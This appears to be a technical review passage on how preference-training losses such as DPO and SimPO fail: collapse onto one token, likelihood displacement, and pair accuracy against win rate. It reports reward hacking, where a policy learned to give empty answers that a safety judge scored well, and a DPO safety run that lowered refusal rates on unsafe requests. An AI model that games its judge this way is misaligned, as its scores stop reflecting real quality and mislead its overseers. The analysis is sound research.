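The most extreme result is in *ECHO* (2026), where Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank four possible responses to a driving situation by how serious the physical consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the tuned model put the best response first 99.5% of the time and ordered more than 94% of pairs correctly. But 96% of the answers it wrote itself were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated "textt", a fragment that the original model had ranked far down its list of possible next tokens. Training lasted only 504 steps, or three passes over the data.

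The training loss scored each response by its average log-probability per token and used no reference model. For lists of two responses, the loss would be SimPO without the target margin.

### How one token takes over

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h_t$. It multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Adding $x$ to one token's logit raises that token's log-probability relative to every other token's by $x$ nats.

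Preference training changes the hidden states. Li and colleagues split the change at each position into a part $\bar b$ that is the same everywhere and a remainder $r_t$:

$$h_t^{\text{tuned}} = h_t^{\text{original}} + \bar b + r_t$$

The common-mode offset, $\bar b$, pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts, and for chosen and rejected responses. The cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected offsets, which is 1 for identical directions, ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

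The offset is the same at every position, so it favours the same tokens everywhere. Suppose one irrelevant token has a log-probability of −20 nats at every position, and the offset raises its logit by 35 nats and leaves the other logits unchanged. That token is then 15 nats ahead of all the others combined, so every other token's log-probability falls by 15 nats.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
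| Chosen response, per token | −2 | −17 |
| Rejected response, per token | −3 | −18 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the irrelevant token | 0.000000002 | 0.9999997 |

The model would now write the irrelevant token almost every time, but it still ranks the pair correctly and by the same margin, so a loss that depends only on the margin doesn't change.

In real models the effect varies a little between positions, so the cancellation is only approximate. Li and colleagues measured it by adding a tuned model's offset to the original model's hidden states. In four collapsed runs, the offset lowered the scores of chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but moved the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on an average list.

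This explains why the loss doesn't limit the offset, but not why the offset grows. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for some of the growth. When the team trained only on the chosen responses, with no ranking loss, a shared offset still appeared, though it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4 nats. The ranking loss seems to determine whether the offset turns towards a single token.

### Adding and removing the offset

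The offset could still be a by-product of the collapse rather than its cause, so Li and colleagues tested this in four ways. They first gave the original model only the offset or only the remainder. The runaway token became the most probable one at nearly every position in the rejected responses when the model was given the offset, but rarely when it was given the remainder.

They then retrained the driving model with a loss that ignored the offset when scoring rejected responses. The offset kept most of its length, but it no longer pointed at one token, and the model didn't collapse. This suggests that the ranking loss had lowered the rejected scores partly by raising an unrelated token, which also lowered the chosen scores.

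Adding the offset to an untuned model made the runaway token dominate its answers to every held-out prompt, but random shifts of the same size did not. When the team removed the part of the offset that favoured this token, the model repeated a different one. This suggests that the repetition depends more on the direction of the offset than on any particular token.

Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits during generation reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Correcting only the runaway token's logit left 22% degenerate. The repaired model wrote normal text but didn't use the answer format the task required, because it had never learned that format. It could pick the best of four responses almost perfectly, but it couldn't write such a response itself.

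### How common the collapse is

Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six collapsed within the original 504 steps, and eight more collapsed within six times that number. Twelve of these 14 models settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B was the clearest exception. The log-probability it assigned to rejected responses fell by more than 30 nats per token, but its own answers stayed nearly as fluent as before.

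The fourteen collapsed runs include any run in which one token takes most of the probability that the other tokens have lost, even if most of the sampled text is readable. An automatic check for repetitive or otherwise degenerate text flagged 96% of answers from the collapsed Llama-2-7B, but only 18% from Llama-3.1-8B and 8% from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

That check flagged none of Gemma-2-9B's answers, although 11 of the 12 saved samples kept returning to forms of one word. It can also miss a loop that starts only after the visible answer has ended, or a long file path that keeps changing. The fourteen collapses are good evidence that this internal shift is common under the per-token ranking loss, but weaker evidence of how often a user would see broken text.

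### How far each loss pushes

The driving runs used a very small $\beta$, 0.12 for most lists, and this matters because $\beta$ determines how large a margin the loss keeps asking for. A logistic loss never stops pushing altogether. But once the margin, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches 5, a pair's weight in training has fallen to about 1% of its value at zero margin. Li and colleagues treat this as the stopping point and call the corresponding margin per token the loss's **demand**:

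$$\text{demand} = \frac{5 + \gamma}{\beta} \;\text{ for per-token scores}, \qquad \text{demand} = \frac{5}{\beta\,|y|} \;\text{ for summed scores}$$

Here $\gamma$ is SimPO's target margin, which is zero for the plain ranking loss, and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The demand is about 42 nats per token for the ranking loss with $\beta = 0.12$, and 2.4 for SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. Ordinary DPO sums over the whole response, so its demand is only about 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average length of 182 tokens.

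On UltraFeedback, the study's second dataset, the original Llama-2 typically gave its top token a log-probability 17.5 nats higher than that of the eventual runaway token. The model collapses only if the offset closes that gap. A loss with a target of 42 nats keeps training the model long after DPO's loss has almost stopped doing so.

The table shows the results of training with each loss on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The shorter runs made three passes over the data and the longer ones nine. Degenerate answers are repetitive or nearly empty. To compute the win rate, the team used Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model, to compare each trained model's answers with its starting model's on 300 held-out prompts.

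| Loss and starting model | Demand | Passes | Pair accuracy | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 3 | 68% | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference model | 42 | 9 | 71% | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 3 | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all weights trained | 2.4 | 9 | 76% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 3 | 63% | 3% | 68% |
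| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 9 | 64% | 1% | 66% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 3 | 67% | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 9 | 75% | 0% | 34% |

Ordinary DPO did not collapse even after nine passes. It adds up the score over the whole response, so a small difference per token is enough for a low loss. The reference model doesn't explain DPO's stability, since adding one to the per-token loss failed to prevent the collapse.

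Demand predicts the single-token collapse better than it predicts the win rate. After three passes, SimPO training from the base model gave a lower win rate than the ranking loss, although hardly any of the SimPO model's answers were repetitive. Many were instead strings of unrelated words. Adding SimPO's offset to the original model didn't reproduce this damage, so the offset can't fully explain it.

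Although 99% of the collapsed ranking model's answers were degenerate, Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred them on 25% of prompts, and a second reward model, ArmoRM, preferred them on 6%. For another run, the win rates were 24% with Skywork-Reward-V2 and 45% with ArmoRM. The Llama-2 base model had no instruction tuning, so its answers were often poor, and reward models may be unreliable on text this unusual. Li and colleagues use these win rates only to compare runs.

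### Pair accuracy against win rate

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to have lower win rates. The rank correlation was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as judge and −0.79 with ArmoRM.

Most of this correlation comes from a gap between two groups of runs. Six runs used either DPO or an extra supervised term that keeps the chosen responses probable. Their accuracies were 63% to 66% and their win rates were 52% to 68%. The other eleven had accuracies of 67% to 76% and win rates of 6% to 26%. Within those eleven, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.3. As in the comparison of online and offline training by Tang and colleagues, the training method affects both measures. A developer therefore can't use the −0.78 to predict how much the win rate will drop if accuracy rises by a point.

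The two SimPO runs that started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B are more useful for that purpose. They used the published SimPO settings and differed mainly in the amount of training. Going from three passes to nine raised pair accuracy from 67% to 75%, while the win rate fell from 63% to 34%. ArmoRM gave almost the same figures. The longer run is another case of over-optimisation, and its text had clearly changed. The negative log-likelihood of the tuned model's answers under the starting model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. No answers were repetitive, so a repetition check would not have flagged the worse model.

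This run used a single seed and made nine passes over the same pairs, which is more than most developers would use. Most of the other runs in *ECHO* started from base models, which developers rarely preference-tune directly. The results show that a model can have nearly perfect pair accuracy even if it can't write, but they don't suggest that ordinary DPO is likely to produce such a model.

The margin is a poor warning sign, because the runaway token began to take over at 13 to 27 nats in one model and at 44 to 59 in another. Tracking which tokens the offset favours worked better. In seven of the nine models with detailed records, the eventual runaway token was already among the eight most favoured before it took over, sometimes as much as 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this by analysing finished runs, so nobody has yet shown that it works as a warning during training.

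### Agents that forgot how to do their tasks

Broken text is easy to spot by reading it, but a model can also stay fluent while losing the ability to do its job. This happened to some of the agents in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. The agents are built on Qwen3.5-9B and handle customer-service requests in tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 tasks. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools to look up or change records, and the benchmark checks whether it completed the task.

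The training data came from the agent's own attempts. Where one attempt at a task had succeeded and another had failed, the developer found the point at which they diverged and made a preference pair from the two actions. This produced 161 pairs. The paper gives the training measures for three of the 16 DPO configurations:

| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Pair accuracy | Result on the tasks |
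|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best average score |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

The paper defines the chosen reward as the implicit reward of the successful action, without the factor $\beta$. By that definition, the third configuration made the successful actions about a third as probable as before. It also had the highest accuracy and the largest margin, so anyone selecting by either measure would have chosen the worst of the three configurations.

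These three examples can't establish that the sign of the chosen reward is the best guide, which the paper concludes from all 16. Choosing the example with the smallest margin would also have picked the best of the three. Both the falling chosen reward and the growing margin could just be effects of more training.

The benefit of the best configuration was modest too. The average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355. Scores rose on 12 airline tasks and fell on 7. The developer built the pairs, compared the configurations and measured the final score on the same set of tasks, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on new tasks.

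Pair accuracy can also be high because the pairs are easy to tell apart. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two DPO runs that reached pair accuracies of 98.5% and 92.6%. The chosen responses had an implicit reward of about 95 in both runs, but the rejected ones had −76 in the first and +23 in the second. In 88% of the first run's pairs, only one response contained a block of reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the second run's pairs. A model could therefore get most of the first set right by checking for the block.

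### One margin, three different effects on skill

In the agent experiments, the chosen responses became less probable as performance fell. Yuan (2026) found in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* that skills can disappear even when the chosen responses do not become less probable. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalised version of DPO, plus a supervised term that rewards the model for keeping chosen responses probable. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the preference loss's demand is about 10 nats per token by the formula above, far more than ordinary DPO's.

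Over 180 training steps, the implicit reward margin grew to about 7. Dividing by $\beta$ gives 14 nats per token, so each token of a rejected response became on average about a million times less probable relative to the reference model. More than 96% of the margin came from this drop, while the probability of the chosen responses barely changed. The margin on held-out pairs was almost as large as on the training pairs, which by itself would look like successful learning.

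Yuan then tested three skills involving US company filings, with 160 questions for each. The model had to extract three fields from a passage, write a tool call in a structured format, or classify a query by writing one of five category labels. The table shows the average over eight seeds.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 points | −1.80 to +0.86 |
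| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 points | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Choosing a label | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 points | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan used an equivalence test, which counts a skill as preserved only if the whole interval lies within a range set in advance, here 5 points either way. An ordinary significance test can find no difference simply because the data are noisy. Extraction passed the equivalence test, but the tool-call task did not. It lost 3.5 points on average, and its interval reached −5.31, so the test could not rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

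The scoring rules mattered even more. Partway through training, when the margin was about 3, extraction accuracy was 62% under a strict comparison with the expected answers. Most of the apparent errors were answers that gave a section as "1" instead of "Item 1". Once the scorer accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%. A developer relying on the strict score would have wrongly reported that the model's extraction skill had collapsed.

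The label task had a real format problem at the same point. About 20% of its answers used labels that were not among the five options, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end this had fallen to 11%, but the share of answers with a valid label that was wrong had risen from 15% early in training to 26%. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 64% while the margin more than doubled. Testing only the final model would have missed the worst of the format errors, and the partial recovery hid a steady rise in answers that were valid but wrong.

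The log-probability of the correct test answers better indicated which skills had declined. It fell by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for labels. These drops put the tasks in the right order but understate the gap between the last two, since the label task lost more than eight times as many points as the tool-call task.

The size of the margin also depended on whether the model was compressed. Yuan trained the model with its original weights compressed to 4 bits each. The average margin was 7.12 on this compressed model but 2.95 when the same trained additions ran on the uncompressed model. For one type of pair, the margins differed by a factor of more than three, enough to change which type had the larger margin. Two developers could therefore report very different margins for the same training run.

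The study covers one small model, three tasks and synthetic pairs that were easy to separate. It had no run without the supervised term, so it can't show which part of the training caused the damage. About two thirds of the chosen responses were long pieces of analysis, and the task with the worst damage required a single label. This is consistent with training on long prose interfering with very short answers, but three tasks are too few to test that explanation.

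*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) makes a broader claim about margins and reasoning, but on weaker evidence. The study trained 7-billion-parameter models with 13 values of $\beta$. In LLaMA-2-7B, models with larger final margins scored lower on logic questions (correlation −0.91), but in Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27. The logic score used only three questions and compared the log-probabilities of fixed answers, not answers the model wrote. Mistral did best on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with $\beta$ at 0.02. Pollanen describes its logic score at that setting as strongly negative, but the published value is −0.02, close to the top of its range.

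### Winning more comparisons while losing skills

Online training avoids some of the problems with fixed pairs, but the policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. They recorded each tuned model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks and its win rate against its starting point.

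The main aim was to compare random and active selection of answer pairs for labeling. Active selection picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

The comparison also produced models with higher win rates but lower benchmark accuracy. With DeBERTa, an older, weak reward model, as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness prompts under random selection, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The loss was fairly consistent across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

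Larger average losses in the same experiment are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points on average, but the standard deviation was 16 points. With three seeds, those figures fit one run that lost nearly 30 points and two that barely changed. Win rates also varied widely, so the run that lost its skills may also have had a low win rate. The averages therefore don't show that any single run combined a high win rate with a large loss of skills.

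In one training run, Beaver-7B, a reward model built for safety, judged answers from Gemma-2B. The sampled answers averaged 206 characters at the start. After 300 steps, 15 of the 16 sampled answers were empty, and from step 500 all of them were. The win rate by then was above 70%. The judge may have scored empty answers well because they can't contain anything harmful.

Benchmarks alone might not have revealed this problem. The accuracy score Oh and colleagues used depends on which of several given options a model assigns the highest probability, so a model can score well without generating any text. Reading a few generated answers would have revealed the problem immediately.

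Stronger judges helped, but not always. When models from the GPT-5 family judged the answers, average benchmark accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. But with Skywork-Reward-V2, a much stronger reward model than DeBERTa, all three smaller models lost 9 to 10 points on average when trained with random selection on UltraFeedback, again with large differences between seeds. The GPT-5 configuration also used a learning rate one fifth as high, so the judge may not fully explain the better results.

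## Experiments on the falling probability of preferred answers

The tool-calling agents that lost their skills had also become less likely to take the successful actions they had learned from. Such a fall is not a reliable warning sign, because DPO often makes chosen responses less probable even in runs that go well. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an example in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's data. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308 nats, while that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437. The gap between them grew from 12 to 129 nats, so the model had learned the preferences very well by DPO's own standard. This took 1,000 passes over the data, far more than developers normally use, but smaller falls are common.

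A model will practically never write that exact response, whether its log-probability is −247 or −308 nats, so the fall matters only as a clue to which other answers have gained probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and divided it into two kinds. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

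### Single-token experiments

To see which tokens gain the probability that preferred answers lose, Razin and colleagues used one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with the statement in each prompt. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows averages over ten runs with different prompts, measured at the point in training where the preferred token's probability had fallen most.

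| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
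| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the tokens that gained the most probability were variants of "Yes" that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. In the smallest fall, from 0.65 to 0.44, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. Judging these two runs only by the chosen token's probability would therefore make the benign one look worse.

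In all three catastrophic cases, the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Displacement does not require long responses, large datasets or fine-tuning before DPO, which earlier papers had suggested as causes. These runs used one prompt and one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues got similar results from base models without that fine-tuning.

### How a preference for "No" can favour "Yes"

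Each token has a vector, which is its row of the matrix $W$ that produces the logits. Training raises "No" relative to "Never" by moving the hidden state towards the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never". This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in the direction of that move.

An invented example with one-number vectors illustrates the effect. Suppose the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is +1, and training therefore raises the hidden state by 1 without changing the vectors.

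| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rose from 8:1 to about 22:1, as intended. But "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

The same interference can happen with longer responses. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. A small DPO step on one pair then changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

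$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The first term is the effect of pushing the chosen response's probability up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response's probability down. If the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen response's probability falls.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that uses only the first term. By this theorem, a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts. A response that appears only once, as the winner, has won 100% of its comparisons, and the model always predicts less than that, so the response's probability should rise at every step.

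In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the chosen response's probability rose after one step on a single pair, but many chosen responses became less likely after one step on a whole batch. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which let the update for one response affect others. The single-token runs show that displacement can occur without other pairs, since the two responses in one pair can interfere with each other. The theorem is best read as describing the direct effect of an update on a response, before any side effects.

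*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another side effect, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token during training moves most of the probability to whichever token was already the most likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and one gradient step on their logits pushes down the last. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.683, 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002. The most likely token gains 0.083, mostly from the two middle tokens, because the last token has only 0.01 to lose.

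In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response can offset this. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position and the model can adjust each logit separately, the effects on the other tokens cancel out and the chosen token must gain probability. Once the two responses diverge, though, their contexts differ, and no upward push offsets the downward push in the rejected response. The collapse onto a single token described in the previous section is a more extreme case of both responses losing probability.

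### Predicting which pairs cause the fall

Razin and colleagues turned their analysis into a score that a developer can compute before training. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the hidden states at every position in each response, giving $H_w$ for the chosen response and $H_l$ for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the expression for the DPO step with the sign reversed and gradients replaced by hidden states, so a high score predicts a large fall in the probability of the preferred answer.

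To test whether the CHES score, a measure of similarity between the two responses in a pair, predicts the fall in the chosen response's probability, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of chosen responses fell. That probability fell sharply after training on the highest-scoring pairs and rose after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures of similarity, one of them the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall.

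Some of this success may come from length. Nearly all hidden states in these models have positive inner products with each other. In the extreme case where every position had the same hidden state $h$, the score would reduce to

$$|y_w|\,\big(|y_l| - |y_w|\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

The score would then be high when the rejected response was longer, whatever either response meant. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. The ranking test shows that the score predicts displacement, but can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of length. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues switched to a length-normalised version of the score.

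### A safety run that taught models to comply

The strongest evidence that displacement can do harm comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a small reward model chose between them.

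After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models were trained only to refuse, so the drop was not the trade-off developers often accept to make a model more helpful.

Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the prompts had two refusals in their pair. Such a pair trains the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like training on "No" over "Never", and doesn't directly train it to keep refusing. Choosing the winner of each tie at random gave similar results, so the small reward model's ranking of refusals doesn't explain them.

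The team then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Less training on the smaller set could explain why the rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. Adding a supervised term to keep the chosen responses probable also raised the rates, but by less than filtering did.

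Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction tuning, since DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants. An answer to a cooking question has many similar answers that are also acceptable, but the responses similar to a refusal may include a partial answer to a dangerous request.

### Why some fall may be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, go further and argue that chosen responses should become less probable in the usual DPO procedure. Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of answers sampled from the reference model:

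$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This follows from the definition of KL divergence, taken here in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. The average therefore starts at zero and must be negative once the policy differs from the reference model.

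The second step connects this average to the chosen responses. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on those responses. If the fine-tuning works perfectly, the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward must also be negative.

We can see how much depends on that assumption by letting $p$ be the actual distribution of chosen responses. Without any assumption about the reference model,

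$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the room for improvement that remains after fine-tuning. If it is zero, the average can only fall, but if it is large, the chosen responses can become more probable.

For example, suppose 80% of the chosen responses to a prompt are answer A and 20% are answer B. If the reference model already assigns these probabilities, training cannot raise the average log-ratio of the chosen responses above zero. If DPO moves the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the average is −0.14 nats, even if A is the better answer. But if the reference model starts at 50% for each and DPO moves it to 80% and 20%, the average is +0.19 nats.

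Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, and the results matched what the identity predicts. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined. Without fine-tuning, the rewards showed little overall trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

However, the probability of chosen responses also falls when the reference model was not fine-tuned on them. This happened in the single-token experiments, whose base models had no fine-tuning on chosen answers. In a larger example, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started from a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on UltraChat and ran DPO on pairs from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The average log-probability of chosen responses still fell. In such cases the trained policy fits the chosen responses worse than the reference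 model did, and the argument in *From r to Q* does not explain why.

The assumption also fails in the safety experiment, for another reason. Both responses in each pair came from the reference model, so the expected implicit reward of its samples had to fall. But the average for the chosen responses could still have risen, because they were a selected half of those samples.

Even when the assumption holds, the argument doesn't limit how far the probability of chosen responses can fall or show which answers gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO may move probability from all of the training data to "extrapolated responses" and overfit. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) more optimistically suggests that, because chosen responses often lie near the reference model's peaks, learning a broad set of preferences may flatten those peaks and spread the probability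 over many good answers. The fall in the probability of chosen responses can't confirm this hypothesis, because it doesn't show which answers gain.

### Win rate as the chosen reward falls

In their later study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues checked how the falling probability of preferred answers relates to answer quality. For the summarisation runs described earlier, they plotted each model's win rate against the average implicit reward of preferred answers in held-out data. As this reward fell, the win rate first rose and then declined, much as it did when they plotted it against KL divergence.

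The resemblance makes sense if the reference model roughly matches the chosen responses. The chosen reward then measures distance from the reference model, and both useful and harmful changes increase that distance, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone which side of the peak a model is on.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some decline in the probability of preferred answers is harmless and even necessary for improvement. Their plots support the claim that it is harmless, since the models that improved had lower chosen rewards, but they don't show that these models needed the decline to improve.

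Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump using a measure that doesn't involve the reference model. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using three losses, with six settings for each. They measured the chosen responses' log-probability per token and used a reward model to estimate how often each tuned model would beat competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results usually came at middling values. The models that gave chosen responses the highest probability did not do best, and neither did those with the widest gap between the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses.

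The best probability level for chosen responses also depended on the task. Models that gave chosen responses a higher probability answered factual questions more accurately on two standard tests. Models that gave them a lower probability produced more varied text, which Shi and colleagues credit for some of the early improvement in win probability. A developer building a fact-finding tool might therefore want a smaller fall in probability than one building a writing assistant.

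### Keeping the chosen response probable

If the fall itself were the problem, preventing it should produce better answers. Yang and colleagues tried this with DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This weakens the downward push on the rejected response's probability and so reduces the side effect on the chosen one. The gradients for the two responses pointed in broadly the same direction in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, so for most pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also tends to lower that of the chosen one.

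As intended, smaller values of $f$ made chosen responses more probable and reduced implicit reward accuracy. A high value of 1.05 quickly led to unreadable text. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o graded out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO ($f = 1$) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
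| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |

A moderate shift helped Llama a little. For Qwen, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO, but some schedules that changed $f$ during training did, and the best scored 7.04. With $f$ at 0.5, both models scored well below DPO.

Yang and colleagues also report that perplexity on chosen responses was 4.5 with $f$ at 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. Perplexity is calculated directly from log-probability per token, and these figures differ by about 1.4 nats. They confirm that the method kept chosen responses more probable, but the same setting didn't raise either model's MT-Bench score. DPO-Shift did win more direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge had to consider how close each response came to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to stay close to the chosen responses.

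*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the probability that moves from the two answers in a training pair to other answers. In its example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B is preferred to A in the only training pair. The numbers for the two policies below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Both policies make B twice as probable as A, so they have the same DPO loss.

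| Answer | Reference model | Probability leaves the pair | Probability stays in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| B (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| C (not in the data) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty when the combined probability of the pair changes:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

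The penalty is $0.72\lambda$ for the policy in the middle column and zero for the one on the right. For real responses, Im and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities because the raw ones depend heavily on length. The penalty then only approximates the constraint that the total stays constant.

They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared N-DPO with two cruder ways of keeping the chosen response's probability from falling. One adds a supervised term to the loss, and the other, DPOP, penalises any fall below the probability the reference model gives that response. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

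| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |

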